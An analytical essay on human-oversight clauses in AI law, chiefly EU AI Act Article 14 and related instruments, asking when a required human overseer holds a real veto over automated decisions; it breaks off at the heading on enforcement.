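# Human-oversight clauses in AI law as potential veto points

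## What human-oversight clauses are and why their force matters

A human-oversight clause is a legal provision that requires a human to supervise, review or make a decision in which an automated system plays a part. Such clauses now cover software that sorts job applicants, apps that assign delivery work, and weapons that can pick their own targets. Depending on the clause, the overseer, the person who supervises the system or reviews its decisions, may have real power over the outcome or little more than an instruction to watch a screen.

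Suppose a logistics company uses an AI system to score CVs, and applicants below a certain score get a rejection email the same evening. After a few weeks, the recruiter assigned to oversee the system notices that it rejects many people with gaps in their work history, including some she would have invited to interview, such as a forklift driver who had been ill for a year and several parents returning from leave. She tells her manager that the system is wrongly rejecting people and that she wants to stop it. The manager has four hundred posts to fill before Christmas, thinks the errors are tolerable, and wants to keep the system running.

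The law may well require a company to have someone oversee an AI system without settling whether the overseer or the manager prevails when they disagree. The overseer may have the power to switch the system off even if the manager objects. Or she may only be able to say that she wants it switched off, and the manager can then give her job to a colleague with fewer doubts.

### The parties

The EU's AI Act treats CV screening as a high-risk use, the category with its strictest requirements for design and use. Those requirements take effect in stages, and this example assumes they already apply. The provider is the firm that developed the screening software, or had it developed, and markets it under its own name. The logistics company is the deployer, because it is an organisation "using an AI system under its authority", according to the Act's definition as quoted by the German engineering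 association VDE. An organisation that builds its own screener and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, and the applicants are the affected persons. Workers' representatives and the regulator are less directly involved. The representatives are unions, works councils or elected delegates with legal rights to information, consultation or consent. The regulator, for most purposes under the Act, is a national body called a market surveillance authority.

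The most important relationship in the example is between the recruiter and the deployer. The company pays her, sets her tasks and can promote or dismiss her, and she is supposed to check the company's own system. The provider designed the tools she works with but will probably never meet her.

The requirement that a human oversee the CV screener starts as a duty on the provider. Under Article 14 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026), the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables overseers, among other things, to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the company, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and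 must support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). The recruiter therefore gets her task from her employer, and neither article directly places an obligation on her or gives her a right.

Article 26 obliges the company to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. In some circumstances, the EU's data protection law also gives people a right to have a human involved. The forklift driver, not the recruiter, decides whether to use that right.

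The same idea can therefore be a duty for the provider, a task for the overseer and a right for the affected person, and these are easy to confuse. A duty to install a stop button, for example, is a requirement about a product and does not specify who may press the button or whose objections they may override.

Workers' representatives come in through a duty to inform. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell them, and the workers concerned, that the system will be used on those workers. Screening the CVs of outsiders may not trigger this duty at all, whereas ranking the company's own staff for promotion with the same software plainly would. (National law on works councils can reach a good deal further.)

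If the company, as deployer, has reason to consider that the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. The recruiter's complaint could give the company such a reason, but the company has to make that judgment, and in the example her manager speaks for the company. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures, so the manager can cite the same article that the recruiter cites for her "authority".

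### Four instruments

Together, four sets of rules cover most of the situations in which such an argument might arise, and they give humans rather different roles.

The AI Act, a regulation the EU adopted in 2024, binds providers and deployers, whether they are companies or public bodies. Under Article 14, a human supervises a high-risk system while it operates and can step in.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and binds nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Its Article 22 covers solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly serious way. Subject to exceptions, it gives the person affected a right to have a human involved, rather than setting up a standing supervisor.

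The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers people who find work through apps, such as those for food delivery and ride-hailing. About 43 million people in the EU do such work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive binds member states, which must impose its rules on the platforms. The rules include human review of significant decisions and a chance to contest them, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Only a human may make some of the most serious decisions, such as closing a worker's account.

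The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal policy that applies to the department's own organisations, including the military services and combatant commands. The department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer also notes that, contrary to a common belief, US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

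The people in these roles also answer to different superiors. The recruiter can resign, and she can go to a labour court if her employer punishes her, while a soldier who refuses an order faces military discipline.

### Regulation, directive, internal policy

An EU regulation applies directly, without national legislation, so a recruiter in Lisbon can point to the same sentence of Article 14 as a recruiter in Tallinn. Changing it takes the EU's full legislative procedure, though the July 2026 text of the AI Act already includes amendments from a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A regulation still leaves a lot to national law. Whether the logistics company may dismiss its recruiter for pressing the stop button depends largely on employment law, which differs from country to country.

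An EU directive sets a result that every member state must reach and leaves each state to write the national law that achieves it. Until a state has done so, the people the directive is meant to help may have little to rely on. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that an individual cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against another private party, a category that includes delivery platforms.

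The Platform Work Directive currently has this problem. The deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three states that had adopted theirs (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), with about half of the other 24 still debating legislation. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four. A courier in Tallinn can now cite an Estonian statute when an app cuts off her income, while a courier in Lyon must rely on the GDPR and existing French law because the French government was still drafting its law at the start of December. States that miss the deadline risk fines. Late laws may also be weak, and Stawiska reports union warnings that some countries plan to use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws. The human reviewer required by the directive could therefore have somewhat different powers across the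 27 countries, and most of them have not yet written the role into national law.

Unlike a European directive, the American directive is an order that the Department of Defense gave itself, and no legislature voted on it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the rewrite of January 2023. The rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but, Breaking Defense reported, imposed no major new limits on the development of autonomous weapons. Congress has since required the secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has not required its own approval for changes.

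The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructed the secretary in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. This is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no replacement text appears to be public. The memorandum also contains a standard disclaimer that it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the United States. An operator's role under this sort of policy lasts only as long as the department's leadership, or the president, chooses to keep it. The recruiter's role under the AI Act is more secure, because neither her manager nor her government can repeal Article 14.

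### Why the force of a clause matters

Lawmakers say they require oversight to protect people. The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, with no mention of the balance of power between employers and staff. Even if protection is the only aim, the force of the clause matters a great deal. If the recruiter can only watch the system, the forklift driver gains very little from her presence, while the company can tell him that a human was in charge. If she can stop the system on her own judgment, he is better protected, but four hundred posts may stay empty because she misread a pattern in the rejections.

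Human-oversight clauses also raise a political question that extends well beyond hiring. Strikes and refusals work because those in charge need other people's labour. An employer needs someone to run the depot, and a ruler who orders troops into a city needs troops who will go. As machines take over such work, that need shrinks, and so does collective leverage, the bargaining power people gain by refusing together or credibly threatening to. Human-oversight clauses work against this by keeping a person in the process even where the machine could manage alone. The roles that the law reserves for humans may end up among the few from which people can still withhold cooperation. Whether withholding it would achieve anything depends on whether the role is a veto point, a step at which a decision cannot lawfully go ahead if a particular person or body refuses. If one recruiter refuses to oversee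 a CV screener, the employer has a staffing problem. If the recruiters at every company that uses the same screener refused in the same week, their employers might have to negotiate, or might discover that the law lets the software run without them. Governments have begun to worry about who else can switch their systems off. NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend or prevent its use. That directive covers suppliers, not operators inside the chain of command.

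## What turns a required human role into a veto point

Political scientists developed the idea of a veto point to explain why some governments can pass a reform while others, facing much the same opposition, cannot. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared how Switzerland, France and Sweden tried to introduce national health insurance and control doctors' fees. Leading private doctors objected in all three countries. By 1970, Swiss politicians had failed repeatedly, French politicians had passed both measures, and Swedish politicians had gone further and put every hospital doctor on a salary.

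Swedish doctors had several advantages: Sweden had the fewest doctors for its population of the three countries, over 90 per cent of them belonged to a single association, and they had a legal monopoly on medical practice. But doctors' power to block a bill depended on the route it had to take. Swiss opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already approved. French governments under the Fourth Republic lacked stable majorities, so parliament could overturn what ministers had decided. The Swedish government could rely on its majority in both chambers. Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies".

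Sweden's parliament also had to consent to these laws, but party discipline made refusal so unlikely that ministers could plan without worrying about it. A recruiter is in a similar position if the law requires her signature and her manager can count on getting it.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) shifted attention from the veto point to whoever occupies it. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their preferences differ more, and when each is more united internally. An overseer who wants exactly what her employer wants therefore adds no obstacle, whatever powers the law gives her. Tsebelis also describes agenda setters, who make take-it-or-leave-it proposals and choose the option they like best from those the others would accept. In the CV-screening example, the company is the agenda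 setter. The recruiter may be able to reject one version of the screener, but the company decides what to offer her next.

### Duty, power and immunity

An overseer's "right" to intervene could mean that she must watch the system, that she may stop it, or that nobody may punish her for stopping it. The American jurist Hohfeld, in *Hohfeld on Rights*, separated such meanings by pairing legal relations. One person's duty corresponds to another's right, one person's power to another's liability, and one person's immunity to another's disability, or lack of power.

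The recruiter's duty to watch the screener is owed to her employer, who can discipline her for neglecting it, but it gives her no control over the outcome. Authority to stop the screener would be a power, meaning the ability to change someone's legal position by one's own act. If she has it, the company can no longer lawfully run the screener once she says stop, whether or not her manager agrees.

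In its strongest form, "may not be punished for stopping" is an immunity. The employer has no power to dismiss the overseer for stopping, so a dismissal letter would have no legal effect. A law that only imposes a duty not to dismiss her is weaker, because if the employer dismisses her anyway, she may be out of work while she sues for compensation.

An overseer can have one of these without the others. In Hohfeld's scheme, a landowner who has promised a neighbour not to sell to a certain buyer can still transfer the land to that buyer, but he breaks his promise by doing so. Likewise, an overseer could have a working stop button and colleagues who obey it, but also a contract that forbids her to press it without permission.

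*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines, notes that American workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, while federal rules for hazardous process plants assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". A worker can therefore leave a dangerous unit but may have no power to shut it down. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

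Missing authority seems to be a common problem with AI systems too. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and analysed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. In most cases where a stop was possible and the harm was informational, economic or social, somebody had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use it.

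### Sign-off power and stop power

Powers over a decision also differ in what happens if their holder does nothing. Under sign-off power, a decision has no effect until the holder approves it, while under stop power, a system keeps running unless the holder interrupts it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels. At level five, the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those levels. They count a compulsory signature as a gate even when signing has become routine.

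Tsebelis notes in a footnote that a veto player judges a proposal against the default outcome, which is usually, but not always, the status quo. The default under sign-off power is that no decision takes effect, while under stop power it is the machine's decision.

This matters most when the overseer is absent. If a rejection is valid only with the recruiter's signature, she can hold up every rejection by not coming to work. If she can only stop the screener, it keeps running in her absence unless another rule forbids the company to run it unattended.

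The American rule for offshore oil and gas platforms, which FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* reproduces, grants a very clear power to stop work. Operators must give all personnel the authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work that creates an imminent danger, and anyone who receives a stop-work order must comply immediately. But a different person, the individual with "ultimate work authority" on the platform, decides when work can resume, after determining that the danger is over. That decision must be put in writing, but the worker who stopped the work does not have to agree to it.

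AI rules are less complete. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully set out when operation may resume.

### Five tests

A required human role works as a full veto point if it passes five tests:

1. The decision is unlawful without this person's act.
2. The person may refuse on their own judgment.
3. The law protects them from reprisal.
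4. The employer or commander cannot quickly replace them.
5. They can lawfully refuse together with others in the same role.

The first two tests concern whether a veto exists, and the other three whether it lasts. A role that fails one or two of the five may still matter a good deal, and real cases often pass a test only partly.

A law can require a human for one outcome of a decision but not for another. Texas forbids firms that review medical treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly". Under that provision, which Perez cites, a machine may approve treatment, but a human must issue any denial. The reviewers can therefore block denials. If they all stopped work, though, patients with doubtful claims might be left waiting, unless another rule treated silence as approval. The provision also doesn't require a particular person,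 so the firm can use any qualified reviewer to issue the denial.

The corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, shows how someone can have the formal power to refuse but little room to use it. The US Justice Department needed a federal court's permission to drop the charges, and asked for it in February 2025. In *US v Adams* (2025), Judge Dale Ho wrote that no objective evidence supported the department's first reason for dropping the case, and that many of the arguments for refusing had merit. He still dismissed the case. American judges have very little discretion to refuse such requests, partly because they cannot make prosecutors prosecute.

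An employer could put an overseer in a comparable position by allowing her to reject outputs only when, say, the measured error rate exceeds 5 per cent. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification would not let a company escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output.

Protection from reprisal can be strong in law and still come late. In a case before the US mine safety commission, FMSHRC (2025), two miners alleged that the company Warrior Met had suspended them for conduct and communications that the Mine Act protects. A judge ordered their temporary reinstatement in May 2021, while the reprisal claims were pending. Neither man went back then because a strike had already begun at the company's mines, and when they did return, they were on probation. Temporary reinstatement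 is much better than compensation years later, but it starts only after the employer has acted, and an overseer who suffers something milder than dismissal may struggle to prove the motive.

The Adams case also shows that officials who refuse an order can be hard to replace. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order to Drop Eric Adams Case Spurs String of Resignations* (2025) reported that Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, resigned rather than drop the charges. Her superiors sent the case to the public integrity section in Washington, where two career officials also resigned. Emil Bove, the official who had given the order, then called in the section's remaining two dozen or so lawyers to find someone to file the motion and conveyed that he could fire anyone who refused, according to Newser's *After Uprising, DOJ Official Drops Adams Case Himself*. At least seven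 prosecutors resigned in all, which Michigan Public (2025) described as the Justice Department's biggest mass resignation in recent memory.

By Friday evening three people had signed the motion, including Bove. One was Edward Sullivan, a lawyer in the public integrity section, whose signature was part of the paperwork the department needed, according to ABC News' *DOJ files motion to dismiss charges in Mayor Eric Adams' case*. The refusals drew a great deal of publicity, but after Sassoon resigned they delayed the motion by about a day.

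Collective refusal is hardest to classify when the power to refuse depends on there being a danger. At Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, a union local and the site's management worked out a stop-work process that later inspired the United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority* (2022), a guide to bargaining for the same authority elsewhere. Workers can thus win the power to stop work through collective bargaining, but they may still have to justify each use separately.

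The offshore rule, for example, covers a whole crew that stops work because everyone smells gas, but a crew that stops over pay would have to rely on strike law. Some cases fall between the two. A crew that has put up with a dangerous valve for months may halt work over it in the week that contract talks collapse, with both a real danger and a real bargaining motive.

### The arithmetic of substitution

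When one approval is enough for a decision to go ahead, adding substitute overseers makes a block less likely, because the employer needs only the most willing of them. If the employer can ask n people and each refuses independently with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. With p at 0.5, one person blocks the decision half the time, but five people all refuse only about 3 per cent of the time.

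If the same five people make one joint decision and stick to it, the chance of a block returns to 50 per cent, even though none of them is more inclined to refuse. The chance rises because the employer can no longer keep asking until one of them agrees.

Giving more people the power to stop a system makes a halt more likely. If any one of m people can halt the system and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of a halt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button, the chance of a halt is about 65 per cent. The halt lasts only until someone with the authority to restart the system does so.

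| People in the role | Sign-off refused by all, acting separately (p = 0.5) | Sign-off refused by all, acting as a bloc (p = 0.5) | System halted by at least one (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 65% |

The formulas are special cases of a model that Sah and Stiglitz built in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) to study how firms choose projects. Their model gives the chance that a project gets at least k approvals from n reviewers. They call an organisation a "polyarchy" if one approval is enough, as it is for an employer looking for one reviewer willing to sign.

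If everyone must approve a project, any one reviewer can block it. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) models this with two reviewers who each approve with probability a. The project passes with probability a(2 − a) if either approval is enough, and a² if it needs both. At a = 0.5, those probabilities are 75 per cent and 25 per cent respectively. The AI Act's two-person check on certain biometric matches requires both approvals.

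*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) argues that when each of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the step happens more often than it should. If the step is approval and any one signatory can give it, the most compliant person decides, whereas if the step is a halt and anyone can press the stop button, the most worried person decides. Employers can therefore reasonably object to giving every overseer a stop button, even if all of them act in good faith.

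All of this depends on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same p, nobody's choice affects anyone else's, and the employer has time to ask them all. Sah and Stiglitz likewise assume that reviewers are equally able and that their individual error rates don't depend on how the organisation is structured.

People in a real dispute respond to each other's choices. If one refusal encourages the next, as may have happened among the prosecutors, the chance of a block lies between pⁿ and p. Threats lower that chance. Even if two dozen lawyers were each 90 per cent likely to refuse, independently of one another, all of them would refuse only about 8 per cent of the time. And if the superior who wants the decision can lawfully sign it himself, as Bove did, his probability of refusing is zero, and so is the chance of a block.

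Members of a bloc may also give in under pressure. Suppose a group of five is 50 per cent likely to vote for a refusal, and each member is then 95 per cent likely to hold to it. The chance that the group votes to refuse and all five hold is about 39 per cent. With twenty-four people, it is about 15 per cent. A group that can lawfully refuse together, and whose members do not fear dismissal, should hold better than one that must coordinate in secret.

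The formula for stop power can also overstate how likely a crowd is to act. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Perez cites the case to show that a button open to everyone may go unused. Perhaps each person assumes that somebody else will act, in which case p falls as m rises. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

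### What a halt costs

A simple measure of an overseer's leverage is the daily cost of a halt multiplied by the number of days until the overseer is replaced or, where the overseer has the power to stop the system, until someone restarts it. This estimates how much a block could cost the employer, which is separate from how likely a block is.

Suppose the logistics company has to read applications by hand whenever its screener is off, and this costs an extra €8,000 a day. If the manager can find a trained substitute within two days, the recruiter's refusal costs the company €16,000. If every trained overseer refuses and a new one needs fifteen working days of training, the cost rises to €120,000. If the recruiter can only press stop and the manager restarts the system after half a day, it is €4,000. (These figures are invented, and strikes in legally required safety roles give better evidence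 on how long replacement takes.)

The daily cost of a shutdown depends on what the employer can do instead. Turning off the screener does not stop the company from hiring, because people can still read CVs. A container terminal that cannot move anything without its control system has no such fallback, so half a day's halt there could easily cost more than three weeks without the screener.

The cost of a threatened refusal should also be multiplied by the chance that the refusal holds. A bloc with a 50 per cent chance of blocking the company for fifteen days creates an expected cost of €60,000. If five overseers decide separately and have only a 3 per cent chance of blocking it for that long, the expected cost is less than €4,000.

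The employer can also break the law. If the company expects to lose €50,000 in fines and damages by running the screener without an overseer, a manager who thinks only about money will not pay €120,000 to avoid that loss. Weak enforcement therefore limits the leverage of even a well-organised group, unless the unapproved decisions would be void or the managers are unwilling to break the law.

This kind of leverage also does not translate directly into influence over the rules. Immergut found that doctors' political victories were never linked to strikes. The associations that won did so because they could reach the voters or members of parliament who could block a bill.

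## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The first four of Article 14's five paragraphs cover what a high-risk AI system must make possible for the people who oversee it. The fifth applies to only one kind of system and forbids deployers from acting on its output until two people have confirmed it. None of these requirements apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

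### A duty to build

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively". The provider of a CV screener might comply by giving the recruiter a dashboard that shows which candidates the software has rejected and why. A screener that sent out rejections without leaving a record the recruiter could follow would not comply.

Under paragraph 2, oversight should address risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

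Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The CV screener might hold every rejection for a day so that the recruiter can look at it, or the provider might instruct the company to have someone reread fifty rejected CVs a week. The provider could also design the software so that no rejection goes out without the recruiter's approval, which would give her something close to sign-off power. But paragraph 3 does not require this, and a provider whose customers want to fill posts quickly has little reason to offer it.

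### The ability to stop a system

Paragraph 4 deals with the overseers themselves. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it is working;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
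- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Points (d) and (e) are better read as guaranteeing a technical ability than as granting authority. They leave open who may order its use and who may forbid it. A lawyer acting for the recruiter would argue that (d) does grant her authority, because it uses the word "decide", and could add that oversight is hardly "effective", as paragraph 1 requires, if she needs permission for every override. But the verb that governs all five points is "enabled", and the provider must do the enabling. A software firm can put a button on the recruiter's screen, but it cannot rewrite her employment contract or release her from her manager's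 instructions.

If the logistics company forbids its staff to press stop without the manager's consent, the button still works, so an inspector would find no fault with the product under paragraph 4. The recruiter can still stop the screener in fact but, in Hohfeld's terms, may have no legal power to do so. Article 26 and employment law determine whether the company's rule is lawful.

The answer would probably be different if the software required the manager's password to stop. The person assigned to oversight could not then interrupt the system herself, and the provider would struggle to show that it had enabled her to. But the company could avoid this problem by making the manager the overseer, because Article 14 does not require overseers to be independent of the people who want the system to keep running.

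Article 14 also does not regulate restarts. If the recruiter stops the screener and the manager switches it back on ten minutes later, the manager has not interfered with anything that paragraph 4 protects.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, or identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match or base a decision on it unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These reviewers therefore have a sign-off power, and the deployer cannot lawfully use the match if they do not review it.

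A stadium operator might check faces at the turnstiles against a list of banned fans, where other laws allow it. If the system matches a man in the queue, and one steward confirms the match but the other is unsure, the operator may not turn him away on the basis of that match.

An operator that needs two confirmations will find it harder to replace reviewers who refuse. If it has five trained reviewers who each refuse half the time, independently of one another, it will fail to get two confirmations in about 19 per cent of cases. If it needed only one, it would fail in about 3 per cent.

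The stewards' power is still fairly narrow. They confirm that the man at the turnstile is the man on the list. A steward who agrees that he is, but thinks the ban is unjust, has no ground under paragraph 5 to withhold confirmation. The operator may also act on other evidence, such as a guard recognising the man. Any two qualified people can give the confirmation, and the paragraph does not protect those who refuse from reprisal.

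The two-person requirement also has a large exemption. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption is not automatic, but national governments can propose the necessary laws and their parliaments can pass them. A government would probably worry most about joint refusal by police officers and border guards. If they began withholding confirmations, the government could seek to remove the requirement by legislation, which a stadium operator cannot do. Paragraphs 1 to 4 would still apply to the system.

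### The provider's product and the deployer's workplace

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 puts a duty on the provider when many of the causes of poor oversight lie with the deployer. Its main example is point (b), which requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Psychologists trace over-reliance on machines partly to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer has far more control over these. For example, the provider cannot reduce the number of CVs a recruiter has to check in an afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to give notice, such as a warning in the manual.

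One proposed reading combines Article 14 with the deployer's duties in Article 26. It would also require deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias, to the extent that the deployers control its causes. Its proponents call this reading plausible, but no court can settle it until the two articles apply.

The same argument applies to the stop button. The provider supplies it, but the recruiter's willingness to press it depends on how her manager responded the last time someone did.

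The Act names automation bias only in a provision addressed to providers. There are decent reasons for regulating providers and for doing so cautiously, but they do not explain why the bias is named only there. The Act borrows from product safety law, which concentrates on manufacturers because one design reaches thousands of workplaces. Laux and Ruschemeier also accept that researchers are still uncertain about what causes automation bias and how to remedy it, which may explain why lawmakers asked only for awareness. Stronger measures could also lead overseers to reject good outputs, harming the deployer and the applicants.

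The 2026 amendment did not change the text of Article 14, but it relaxed a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview, includes CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring among its examples. A system can also qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component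 of one, and product safety law requires an outside assessment of the product before sale. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid this classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing.

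Giving a human reviewer full power to reject an AI system's output does not change whether the system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission says human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the high-risk rules require human oversight, so oversight cannot also exempt a system from them.

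Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself, and must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask for the assessment, but the provider doesn't need their approval before selling the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a CV screener that scores applicants on their work history should stay in the high-risk category.

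Laux and Ruschemeier object in particular to the condition that exempts certain systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". They point out that the Act sets no standard for that review, and that automation bias may lead the reviewer to defer to the machine anyway. Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems, so a provider could rely on the presence of a human reviewer to avoid having to give that reviewer any tools. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check the safeguards against automation bias before using the exception.

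*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the high-risk category for AI in regulated products. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own safety law gives at least equivalent protection.

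### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the CV screener, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

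The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exemption covers later copies of the same model as well as those already sold. If a provider sells the first copy of its screener in November 2027, it can go on selling the same screener in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers companies that use the screener, so the recruiter would lose the benefits of Article 26 too. Few AI products stay the same for long, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

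### Standards and guidelines

A provider cannot tell from words such as "effectively" and "proportionate" how much oversight is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to help. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then one standard had been published, covering quality management, or how a provider organises its own work.

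The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and accepted public comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its table of contents distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. The overseer's power depends a good deal on which of these is used. A recruiter who reads rejections a week after they go out may be able to reverse some of them but cannot prevent them.

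Other headings cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing a system to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, the draft has sections on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent, which suggests that the software may have to enforce the two-person check. No heading mentions disputes between overseers and their employers.

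The draft standard also has a section on testing for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They thought testing every oversight arrangement might be ideal, but expected little willingness to pay for it. The draft seems to go at least part of the way toward that ideal. A test in the provider's laboratory would still miss workplace pressures, such as those on a recruiter whose manager wants four hundred posts filled before Christmas.

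To speed up late AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If this shortcut applies to the oversight draft, the first edition could come into use without any response to a union that wanted it to cover an employer's orders not to press stop.

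The Commission's guidelines do not yet explain whether a deployer may forbid an overseer to use the tools that the provider has to supply. The draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk. It is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems were still to come. The amended Act requires the Commission to cover both Article 14 and Article 26 in them, so they would be a natural place to answer the question.

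### Enforcement and fines

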